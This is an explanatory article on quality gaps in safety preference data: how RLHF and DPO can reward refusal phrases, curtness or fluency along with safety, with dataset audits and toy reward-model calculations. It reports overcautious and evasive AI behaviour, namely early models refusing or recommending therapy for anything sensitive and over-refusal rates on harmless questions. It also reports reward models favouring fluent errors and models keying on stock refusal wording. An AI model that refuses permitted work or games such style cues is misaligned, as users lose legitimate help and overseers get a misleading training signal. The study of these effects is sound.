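# Quality gaps between safe and unsafe responses in safety training

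## Safety preference pairs and the gap in quality

Developers teach language models to handle dangerous requests partly by collecting two answers to the same request, marking the safer one as better, and training the model to write more like it. The two answers usually differ in more than safety, though. The safe one may be a single curt line while the harmful one is a page of fluent advice, or the safe one may be much better written. This difference in quality is the quality gap. Training can reward the difference in quality instead of, or along with, the difference in safety, because the label records only which answer was marked as better.

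Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to read his girlfriend's text messages without her noticing. One answer is "I can't help with that." Another is a friendly, well-organised guide that names a monitoring app, walks him through the installation and explains how to keep it hidden. A third answer also declines, but explains that secretly reading another adult's messages is a betrayal of trust and a crime in many places, and offers to help him put his worries into words.

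Any two of these answers, plus a label for the preferred one, make a preference pair. Practitioners call the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". A labeller following a safety policy would choose either refusal over the guide, but only the pair with the curt refusal ranks bad writing above good writing. The two refusals can also form a pair, and they differ only in quality, since neither helps him spy.

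In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, the model learns to imitate one good answer to each request, so the training needs no comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score, and its training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The language model then generates new answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer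 relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model's own probabilities before this stage.

In these basic forms, RLHF and DPO use no information about why a response was chosen. If the chosen answers in a safety dataset tend to be short, apologetic or neatly formatted, a model can raise its score by copying those traits. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about the style of language. There is no reason to expect a method that picks up style from ordinary comparisons to stop doing so when the comparisons are about safety.

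### Style and helpfulness

The curt refusal is written worse than the guide, because it is abrupt and impersonal and gives no reason. This is the style gap, which covers wording, length, format and fluency. The refusal is also less useful to the man who asked, because it does not tell him how to read the messages. This is the helpfulness gap, which the developer wants in this case. The considerate refusal closes most of the style gap but leaves much of the helpfulness gap in place.

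Only the style gap is plainly a confound, meaning a difference that happens to correlate with safety in the data but should not influence what the model learns. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, their study of DPO data. They say a model should learn to prefer correctness, safety and helpfulness, and should be indifferent to formatting, length and stylistic markers. In their ideal dataset, no single style feature would predict the chosen answer better than chance. That ideal does not apply to helpfulness in a safety pair, because an answer that gave the man everything the guide gives him would not be safe.

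Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labelling scheme in which the ranking of a refusal depends on the request. A language model records attributes of the request and of each answer, and fixed rules turn these into one of five verdicts, which are, from best to worst, helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. Partial compliance here means a reply that neither refuses nor gives anything useful, though the term more often means a reply that gives general information and withholds details that could enable harm. A refusal ranks second if the request is for a method on a sensitive topic, and fourth if the topic is benign.

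None of the recorded attributes covers writing quality. Both refusals to the man's question would therefore get the same verdict under these rules, and the scheme drops tied pairs. This keeps style from affecting the labels, although the answers can still differ in style. The drawback is that a model would not learn from these pairs that the considerate refusal is better than the curt one.

Some withholding serves no safety purpose. The curt refusal also leaves out the offer to talk through what is wrong, though no sensible policy requires that omission. So the policy requires only part of the helpfulness gap, and how much is avoidable depends on the policy's wording. Withholding can also be open or hidden. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, says the model should be open about declining. It need not give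 its reasons, but it should not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is its best. The vague reply is therefore hard to label, because it may be an honest partial answer, a disguised refusal or just weak writing.

### Which way the gap runs

Either response in a safety preference pair can be the better written one. Some pairs set a curt, clumsy refusal against a fluent harmful guide, while others set a polished refusal from a strong model against a rambling, partly incoherent harmful answer from a weak one. Real datasets contain both kinds, mainly because different writers produced the safe and unsafe responses.

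*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in the training data for safety guards, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Dataset builders often take harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without such training. Refusals also tend to be formulaic, while harmful answers have no standard opening. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that most answers in a public safety-tuning dataset combined a stock statement of refusal with an explanation.

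When the safe response is the more polished one, the gap comes largely from pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a common approach and cites an Intel dataset that takes its chosen answers from GPT-4 and its rejected ones from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Developers do this on purpose. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) presents evidence that a model can learn from the difference between answers, improving even when the chosen ones are weak, provided the rejected ones are weaker still. For the open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025), developers accordingly tried to make this difference as large as they could. Before filtering, the chosen answers in their data tended to be longer, by more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) in about a fifth of the pairs.

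In general-purpose data most of this is intended, since the strong model's answers are better. In a safety pair, the same method ties the strong model's whole writing style to the safe label. Curci and colleagues calculated how strong this tie is when the same two models write every pair. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the weak one in 30 percent. Someone who always picks the answer with bullets, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, will find the chosen answer 75 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because each new pair carries the same bias.

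Several well-known safety datasets avoid pairing a strong model's responses with a weak model's. According to Wang and colleagues, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data came from a single 52-billion-parameter model, and the BeaverTails dataset came from a single 7-billion-parameter one. Using one model for both responses should narrow the style gap but will not close it, because a model's refusals still read differently from its cooperative answers.

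A single dataset can also contain quality gaps that point in different directions. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used answers that people had preferred in existing datasets as the chosen responses, and had the model in training write the rejected ones. The model's answers were much longer than the chosen ones on safety prompts but shorter on general prompts. They also contained stray text such as input markers, speaker labels and list symbols, though removing it did not by itself make the trained model safer. In the safety data, the chosen answers were therefore shorter and tidier than the rejected ones, and it is not obvious which a reader would call better written. Reporting the quality gap as one number would probably hide these differences.

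### Rewarded evasiveness

The problem is nearly as old as the use of comparisons in safety training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports on Anthropic's first large effort to train an assistant this way. The researchers collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers, people hired online to chat with the models. For helpfulness, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so that the conversation would keep getting worse and expose more of the model's weaknesses. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

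Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They might recommend therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed over-optimisation for harmlessness, which they thought the data caused. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a hostile prompt. A model only has to recognise a harmful request to give that reply, which is much easier than learning to be useful.

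The way workers chose replies made the problem worse. They always continued from the more harmful reply, so conversations never moved towards a good response, and beyond the first turn the models had no chance to learn what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the person out of it. Meanwhile, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

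They also found that preference models (their name for reward models) trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. A model that has learned nothing useful gets about half the pairs right. To score well below half, it must consistently prefer the wrong reply, so in these data the less harmful reply was usually the one that looked less helpful. Training on a mixture of both sets largely removed the conflict. Neither the below-chance result nor the workers' choices show how much of the difference between replies was style and how much was deliberate withholding.

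Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem in *Constitutional AI*, writing that the assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. They attribute this mainly to an instruction to pick the more harmless reply, and mention in a footnote that having workers look for the more harmful reply may also have contributed. An evasive reply does well under both methods, but under the second, workers could reward "I can't answer that" without liking it, because it won by default when they picked the other reply as more harmful.

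The new aim was an assistant that still declines but always engages and explains its objection. In the first of two stages, a model trained only for helpfulness answered a hostile prompt, usually badly. The researchers then had it criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it, up to four times, and they fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an invented app, and the rewrite calls the plan an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble, without using a stock refusal phrase. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt and another model chose between them using the written principles, so human workers no longer labelled harm.

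The researchers also changed the instructions for the workers who compared the finished models. When two replies were equally harmless, workers were now supposed to prefer the thoughtful one over the evasive one. The new assistant did well by this standard, and the researchers call it virtually never evasive. But because of the new instructions, harmlessness ratings from the two papers do not measure quite the same thing. The older assistant's rating fell late in its training, and the researchers suspect that it was growing more evasive and that workers were now marking it down for that.

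Two details in *Constitutional AI* show how much of the gap remained. With each round of rewriting, harmlessness scores rose and pure helpfulness scores fell, so even a courteous, reasoned refusal lost points for helpfulness. Models trained too long also replaced the old refusal template with a consoling one, telling users who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### What a model might learn from such pairs

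The two directions of the gap suggest two hypotheses about the damage. The first is that the model learns that "safety means low quality". If training keeps ranking clumsy safe answers above fluent harmful ones, the model may come to link safe behaviour with curt, vague or poor answers. This hypothesis predicts worse answers even when the model does not refuse, such as a thin, hedging reply to a harmless question about medication. Askell and Carlsmith raise a related worry, that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might conclude that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how the effects of narrow training spread, without an experiment, though the example resembles the 2022 models' advice to seek therapy.

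If the safe answers in training pairs are consistently polished and the harmful ones clumsy, training may reward polish itself. A well-written harmful answer could then score higher than it should. This hypothesis, that "fluency excuses harm", can apply to a reward model's scores as well as to a chatbot's behaviour. An early hint came when Bai and colleagues tested their preference models for honesty, using a question about how US presidential elections work and two answers written by people. The models strongly preferred a confident, well-written answer with subtle errors to an honest admission of not knowing. This was the worst of a few such failures on a test where the preference model was right 86 percent of the time, and Bai and colleagues note that its training had included only model-written answers. The result also concerns falsehood, and a model that prefers well-written errors would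 not necessarily favour well-written instructions for doing harm.

A third possibility is that quality plays no part, and the model learns only that a refusal phrase marks safety. The data make this easy to learn. Feng and colleagues counted 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for safety guards, and all of them were labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". They also showed that only adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful answer could change a guard's verdict to harmless.

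Kim and Kim tested the effect on chatbots by fine-tuning models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples, with refusals that contained the stock statement alone, the explanation alone, or both. They then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent after training on both parts, 48 percent after the statement alone and 71 percent after the explanation alone. The order was the same for Mistral-7B. Moving the statement from the start of the training refusals to the end, while changing the rest as little as possible, raised Llama's answer rate from 39 to 60 percent.

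These numbers fit the third possibility better than the first hypothesis. A refusal with an explanation is a better answer than a bare one, so if poor quality were causing over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), adding the explanation should have reduced it. Instead, over-refusal got worse. The explanation-only models were slightly less safe, complying with 6 percent of the requests on one harmful test set, compared with 2 percent or fewer for the models trained on both parts. The experiment counted refusals but did not grade the quality of the answers the models gave, which is where "safety means low quality" would show.

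Neither study trained a model on preference pairs. Feng and colleagues audited datasets and tested existing guards, and Kim and Kim fine-tuned their chatbots on single answers, so the results do not establish what a reward model or DPO would learn. However, a model could learn to favor the phrase "I can't" itself whenever it appears mostly in chosen answers. Wang and colleagues list such phrases among the markers that preference training can reward in place of the intended quality.

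## Measuring the quality gap in a dataset

Developers can measure the quality gap in a dataset before using it for safety training. They first score every response separately for safety and quality. Then they count how often the safer response in a pair also has the higher quality score, and compare the length, refusal phrases and formatting of chosen and rejected responses. Finally, they train a small classifier to predict the label from style alone.

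### Two scores for each response

The preference label cannot replace the safety score, because a response can win just by being less harmful than the other one. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had the language model GPT-4o-mini classify each response in two popular datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which comes from Peking University, 82.2 percent of the chosen responses were unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected responses were safe. The percentages they report are enough to work out all four combinations:

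| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Kumar and colleagues call the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted", which seems too strong. In an inverted pair, the chosen response would be unsafe and the rejected one safe, and by their own numbers about 0.3 percent of pairs are like this. The typical pair has two unsafe responses, and the label marks the less harmful one. In HH-RLHF, both responses are usually safe, so the label mostly reflects something else, such as helpfulness. These figures come from one judge model and one safety policy, but in both datasets only a small share of pairs (the first row) have a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

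Some datasets have separate rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers labelled answers in two stages. They first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and marked the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers to each question once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. A fixed rule placed every safe answer above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) kept the separate rankings, expanded the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. The severity levels are useful for the many pairs with two unsafe responses, since they can show how much less harmful the preferred one is.

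But the helpfulness rankings in these datasets don't cleanly measure writing quality. In BeaverTails, helpfulness means how well an answer addresses the question, whatever the consequences. Ji, Liu and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making methamphetamine, which would count as both helpful and extremely harmful. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, annotators must give a bare refusal a helpfulness score of 0 and should score a detailed, well-structured response fairly high even if it raises ethical concerns.

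Under such rules, the curt refusal to help a man read his girlfriend's messages would score 0, and the guide to spying on her would score well. The difference between those scores mixes the style gap with the helpfulness gap. An auditor measuring style needs a separate score for whether the response is clear, fluent and suitably polite for its purpose. A considerate refusal can then get full marks for style even if it gets low marks for helpfulness.

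Annotators also seem to answer more reliably when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes a training method built on separate labels, they agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, but on 61.7 percent when one question covered both. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on 82 percent of safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 62 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 61 percent of harmlessness comparisons.

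Agreement of 62 percent is low for a choice between two responses. Two workers who make mistakes independently and at the same rate would agree that often if each were right only about three times in four. Random mistakes weaken the measured relationship between safety and quality, so an audit with one rater per pair will tend to underestimate the gap. Scoring a few hundred pairs several times each is probably better than scoring the whole dataset once.

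### Counting where safety and quality coincide

With both scores, the auditor can sort the pairs into a two-by-two table. The invented counts below describe 1,000 safety pairs, and for simplicity no pair is tied on either score.

| Invented example | Chosen response is better written | Chosen response is worse written |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is safer | 620 | 230 |
| Chosen response is less safe | 90 | 60 |

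In the 620 pairs at the top left, the chosen response is both safer and better written. These pairs contain good examples of how to decline, but a model cannot learn from them which of the two qualities determined the label, because it would get every pair right by preferring good writing alone.

The 230 pairs at the top right can teach the model that safety matters more than polish, because the safer response won despite its worse writing. One example is a curt refusal preferred to a fluent guide. But these pairs cannot teach the model what a good refusal looks like. Training on them also pushes the model towards a curt style, so too many could teach it to associate safety with low quality.

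In the 90 pairs at the bottom left, the label favours the better-written response over the safer one, which teaches a model that "fluency excuses harm". An auditor should read these pairs by hand. Some will be labelling errors, while in others the safety difference may be so slight that the better-written response deserved to win. Neither score explains the label in the last 60 pairs. The labeller may have made a mistake or judged the responses on something the audit did not score, such as factual accuracy. A model cannot learn either safety or good writing from these pairs.

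Always picking the better-written response, regardless of safety, would match the label in 710 of the 1,000 pairs. The safer response is also the better-written one in 680 pairs, made up of the 620 at the top left and the 60 at the bottom right, where the rejected response is both safer and better written. An even split would be 500. Even with an even split, where the safer response is better written as often as it is worse written, the two responses in each pair could still differ greatly in quality, so the auditor should record the size of the difference as well as its direction.

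It helps to make the table twice, once with the style score and once with the helpfulness score. A gap in helpfulness between safe and unsafe responses is not necessarily a fault, since a safe response to a dangerous request has to withhold something.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, this second table is easy to make. Its helpfulness and harmlessness rankings cover the same pairs, so the rate of disagreement is the share of pairs in which the two rankings differ. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an indirect estimate for the related BeaverTails data. The study used a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model to score answers from a model not yet optimised for either goal. The same answer ranked first under both reward models in only 26.1 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. So in roughly three pairs out of four, the answer that scored as less harmful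 also scored as less helpful. For HH-RLHF, the two reward models agreed in 26.0 percent of pairs.

Ji, Liu and colleagues found a weaker relationship. When they trained a reward model on the BeaverTails helpfulness rankings, its scores did not correlate significantly with whether an answer was safe. The two studies used different reward models and different answers, so their results do not directly contradict each other. An auditor of the dataset needs a count of disagreements between human labels, which neither result provides.

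Tables of real data also need a category for ties. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied medical answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons without knowing which models wrote the answers. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 comparisons with the necessary ratings, the researchers checked whether the clinician had also given the preferred answer a higher safety rating.

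Outright contradictions were rare. Depending on the criterion, the preferred answer had the lower rating in 2.1 to 4.0 percent of votes. But in 39.0 to 46.0 percent of votes its rating was no higher than the other answer's, so the vote carried no positive signal on that criterion:

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated lower | Preferred answer rated no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
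| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

The second column includes the contradictions in the first, so about 42 percent of the votes were ties on harmlessness. In 19.8 percent of votes, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria. Two good answers will often get the same rating on a five-point scale, and the clinician then has to choose between them on other grounds, so these ties don't show that the clinicians ignored safety. But a model trained on such a vote learns about those other grounds and cannot learn which answer is safer.

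### Length, refusal phrases and format

The next comparison uses features that a program can count. For each response, the auditor records the number of words and sentences, any headings, bullet points or bold text, the opening words, and whether it contains a refusal phrase. Bare refusals should be separated from explained ones because they differ so much in quality. The auditor then subtracts the rejected response's value from the chosen one's within each pair, which removes differences that come only from the request.

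How a dataset's builders generated its responses can suggest what to look for. For each prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji, Hong and colleagues generated one response with a model's default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. They filtered out garbled text and kept responses that differed from one another. An auditor might check whether the responses from the default settings are preferred more often, and if so, whether that is because they are safer or more coherent. The BeaverTails answers came from a model running at a high temperature of 1.5, and Ji, Hong and colleagues report that their own dataset has 32 percent less garbled or unclear text.

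Datasets for safety guards usually label single responses rather than pairs, so an auditor can tabulate refusals against the harmfulness label. Feng and colleagues found that virtually every refusal of a harmful prompt in two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, is labeled "unharmful". Refusals make up half of the 21,286 WildGuardMix responses to harmful prompts. Classifiers trained on such data learn to treat refusal wording as evidence of safety.

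A third dataset, Aegis2, takes a different approach by adding 5,200 safe responses written by the language model Gemma-2-27B. Some are direct refusals, while others explain the possible harm, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation somewhere safer. These additions make a response without a refusal phrase less likely to be harmful, but a response with one will still almost always be safe. An auditor should therefore check both how many refusals are safe and how many safe responses are refusals.

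### Predicting the label from style alone

Style features that barely predict the safety label individually can still predict it well in combination. To check for this, the auditor trains a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, on only the style differences between paired responses, without their text or safety scores. The auditor includes each pair twice, once in each order, with the signs of the differences reversed, so that always choosing the first response does no better than chance. The auditor then measures the classifier's accuracy on prompts held out from training.

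An accuracy near 50 percent means that these features do not predict the label, although unmeasured features might. An accuracy of 90 percent means that a model could get most of the labels right without understanding anything about safety, but it does not show that a model trained on the pairs would do so. The auditor should run the test with and without refusal phrases, because they are partly a matter of style and partly the safe behaviour itself. Testing the classifier on pairs from language models absent from its training data also helps. If its accuracy falls sharply, it had probably learned the style of particular models rather than a general difference between safe and unsafe writing.

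Elhassan and colleagues ran a similar test on the clinicians' votes. They predicted each vote from three separate groups of features and measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features do not help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Surface features (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588. The ratings for accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, and whether an answer refused or escalated the case scored 0.0002. All the features together scored 0.731.

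The researchers conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. That is true when each group is scored separately, but the two overlap heavily. Their combined score is 0.731, well below what one would expect if they were independent. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves it by 0.14. Much of the time, then, the clearer and more complete answer was also the safer one, as in the top-left cell of the invented table. One cannot tell from the votes alone which quality the clinicians were rewarding.

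The surface features also reflected more than style. The clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and someone who already prefers an answer may rate it more generously on everything. Completeness is closer to helpfulness than to style. Refusals were rare among these answers, so the tiny score for refusing has little bearing on a safety dataset in which half the responses refuse.

### How an average can hide the gap

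At least one analysis suggests that the problem is small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) compared chosen and rejected responses across the about 169,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. The chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of fewer than three words. Refusal rates were around 72 to 73 percent in both groups. Polite phrases and positive sentiment had almost no correlation with whether a response was chosen.

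They also tested whether such features help a reward model that already reads the text. Their best model picked the chosen response 72 percent of the time without them, 75 percent with length added and 74 percent with refusals added. Adding both, along with scores for toxicity and similarity to the prompt, raised accuracy to 83 percent. So features that were weak individually were useful in combination, which is a good reason to do more than compare averages.

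A refusal rate of 72 percent is hard to believe for a dataset made up mostly of ordinary requests for help. Oprea and Bâra's sample data show whole conversations, in which the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last turn. If their refusal detector was also run on the earlier turns, a refusal there would count for both versions and bring the two rates closer together. The shared turns cannot explain the small difference in length, because they add the same amount to both versions.

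Another possible explanation for the length result is that safety pairs are a minority. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that the helpfulness portion makes up about 73 percent of HH-RLHF. In a second invented example, a dataset has 730 helpfulness pairs and 270 safety pairs. People prefer the longer response in 438 of the helpfulness pairs (60 percent) because they like detail, but in only 60 of the safety pairs (22 percent) because they prefer short refusals to long harmful answers. Across the whole dataset, they prefer the longer response in 498 of 1,000 pairs, so length appears not to matter. Yet always picking the shorter response would be right for 78 percent of the safety pairs.

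A similar reversal occurs in the data from Wang and colleagues, where the chosen responses were shorter on safety prompts but longer on general ones. Gaps can also cancel within the safety subset, if half the pairs favour a curt refusal and the other half a long, polished one. An auditor should therefore report every measure separately for safety prompts, and again for pairs in which the chosen response refuses. The average absolute difference is another useful check, because opposite gaps cannot cancel in it.

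Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the chosen responses in the safety portion of HH-RLHF, about 4,200 in all, and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 43.7 percent were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it.

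By comparison, Kumar and colleagues found that 6.6 percent of chosen responses in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF were unsafe. The two groups used different standards and different parts of the dataset, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the lower one alone would give a very different impression of the safety pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues did not grade the rejected responses, so their audit cannot measure the quality gap, but it does show that many chosen responses were poor. Among the chosen responses that were not harmful, about four in five were failures, and the researchers worry that models trained on this data could learn to fail on purpose.

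## How the gap changes what training rewards

An audit can show that a dataset offers a model several ways to get the labels right. Which of them the model learns depends on how training turns a label into a change in the model's weights. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which each response has a score and only the difference between the scores matters:

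$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) is the score, or reward, of response A, and σ converts the difference between the two scores (the margin) into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.50, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 4 gives 0.98.

### A reward with two features

Suppose a reward model could register only two things about a response, its safety and the quality of its writing, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

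$$r = a \cdot \text{safety} + b \cdot \text{quality}$$

Training sets the weights a, for safety, and b, for quality. The curt refusal to help a man read his girlfriend's messages might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for quality, and the fluent guide 0 for safety and 0.9 for quality. The refusal's margin over the guide is then a − 0.7b.

With a = 1 and b = 2, the refusal scores 1.4 and the guide 1.8. The margin is −0.4, so the refusal wins with probability 0.40. This reward model rewards safety, but it also rewards good writing enough to rank the guide higher, which is the simplest form of "fluency excuses harm". With these weights, a harmful answer outscores the refusal whenever its quality is more than 0.5 higher.

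Suppose a labeller marks the refusal as chosen. Training changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the responses on that feature, multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.60. The responses differ by +1 in safety and −0.7 in quality, so the push is +0.60 on the safety weight a and −0.42 on the quality weight b. The model ends up giving more weight to safety, as the developer wanted, but less to quality, although the labeller did not mean to penalise good writing.

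The outcome of training depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset. The table shows the weights that three invented datasets would produce and how the resulting models would judge two test pairs.

| Training pairs | a | b | Curt refusal beats fluent guide | Considerate refusal beats curt one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clumsy refusals chosen over fluent harmful answers | 2.7 | −1.9 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
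| Safety pairs of equal quality, plus many helpfulness pairs | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Only polished refusals chosen over clumsy harmful answers | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In the first row, training starts with both weights at zero and continues until the margin on the training pairs is 4. Every update changes a and b in the same ratio, so b ends up at −0.7 times a. The model ranks its training pairs correctly, but when it compares two safe refusals, it prefers the clumsier one about four times out of five. A reward model that had learned to associate safety with low quality would behave this way.

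Developers usually add helpfulness pairs, in which both answers are harmless and the better one wins. These pairs raise b. The second row assumes that labellers pick the better of two harmless answers 80 percent of the time when their quality differs by 0.7, and the safer of two equally well-written answers 73 percent of the time. A safety weight of 1 and a quality weight of 2 match both percentages, so this model fits its data as well as any model could. It still scores the guide above the curt refusal, because its training data had no pairs in which a clumsy safe answer beat a fluent harmful one.

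Adding such pairs would eventually fix the problem, but perhaps not quickly. If they make up a tenth of the data and the rest is helpfulness pairs with the same difference in quality, the first update from zero raises b 5.6 times as much as a, and the guide scores higher. Later, the helpfulness pairs affect the weights less because the model already ranks them correctly, while the misjudged safety pairs affect them more. Weights such as a = 3 and b = 2 would rank both kinds correctly, if training continues long enough to reach them.

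The third row reverses the gap. The safe response is now also the better-written one, so both weights rise, and quality supplies about a third of the margin on the training pairs that safety alone should supply. The damage looks mild, since the curt refusal still beats the guide, though with a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.98. But a real reward model can pick up many cues that occur together, such as length, layout and tone. If three separate cues each differed by 0.7 and each gained its own weight, they would supply 60 percent of the margin, and a harmful answer with all three in its favour would beat the refusal.

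### When the data cannot identify the weights

In the first dataset every pair has the same gap, so the loss depends only on a − 0.7b, and many combinations of a and b give the same value. With a = 4 and b = 0, the model's score depends only on safety. With a = 5.4 and b = 2, the score also rises with writing quality. With a = 0 and b = −5.7, the score does not depend on safety and falls as writing quality rises. All three combinations give every training pair a margin of 4, after rounding, and so the same loss.

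In statistical terms, such data do not identify the weights. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help, and testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot distinguish the three models, because all of them would pass. Which combination of weights the model ends up with depends on the starting point and the training algorithm. Starting with all weights at zero gives the combination in the table, which has the smallest weights overall. Real reward models start from a language model that may already favour good writing, so b might stay positive after training, but training on each of these pairs still lowers it.

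Identifying the weights requires pairs with a different gap. If both answers are safe and the better-written one wins, the label depends on b alone. If a safe and a harmful answer are equally well written, it depends on a alone. Pairs with the reverse gap also work, because their labels depend on a + 0.7b, and averaging that with a − 0.7b gives a. Lyu and Rahmani's labelling scheme throws away pairs of two refusals when both get the same verdict, which loses pairs that would help identify b.

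The gap in a real dataset varies from pair to pair, so the data can usually identify the weights on safety and quality in principle. But if most gaps are similar, a few unusual pairs determine how the model divides credit between the two, and errors in those pairs' labels have a large effect. Adding a few hundred pairs with uncommon gaps would probably help more than adding several thousand typical ones.

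### DPO and the pairs it stops learning from

DPO has no separate reward model, but its formula contains one. The paper that introduced it, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and Lambert also stresses this point. For a request x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

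π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and β is a constant, often about 0.1. The reward of a response is β times the logarithm of π/π_ref. The expression inside σ is then the Bradley-Terry margin, so the identification problem also applies to DPO.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the gradient weight σ(−margin), which is the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response being the better one. The trained model and the reference model start out identical, so the margin is initially 0 and the weight is 0.5.

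If every chosen response opens with "I'm sorry", and learning that phrase alone brings the margin to 4, the gradient weight falls to about 0.018, less than 4 percent of its starting value. The model may have learned nothing about why the rejected content is dangerous, but these pairs now provide almost no training signal for learning it. A training loss that collapses very early can be a sign of this problem.

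There is some reason to expect the model to learn the style cue first. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li analysed DPO in a simplified setting that updates only the model's last layer. They found that the model learns a preference faster when its internal representations of the two sides are easier to tell apart. They studied personas and behaviours and did not compare style with safety, but a stock apology and an eager "Sure" are very easy to tell apart.

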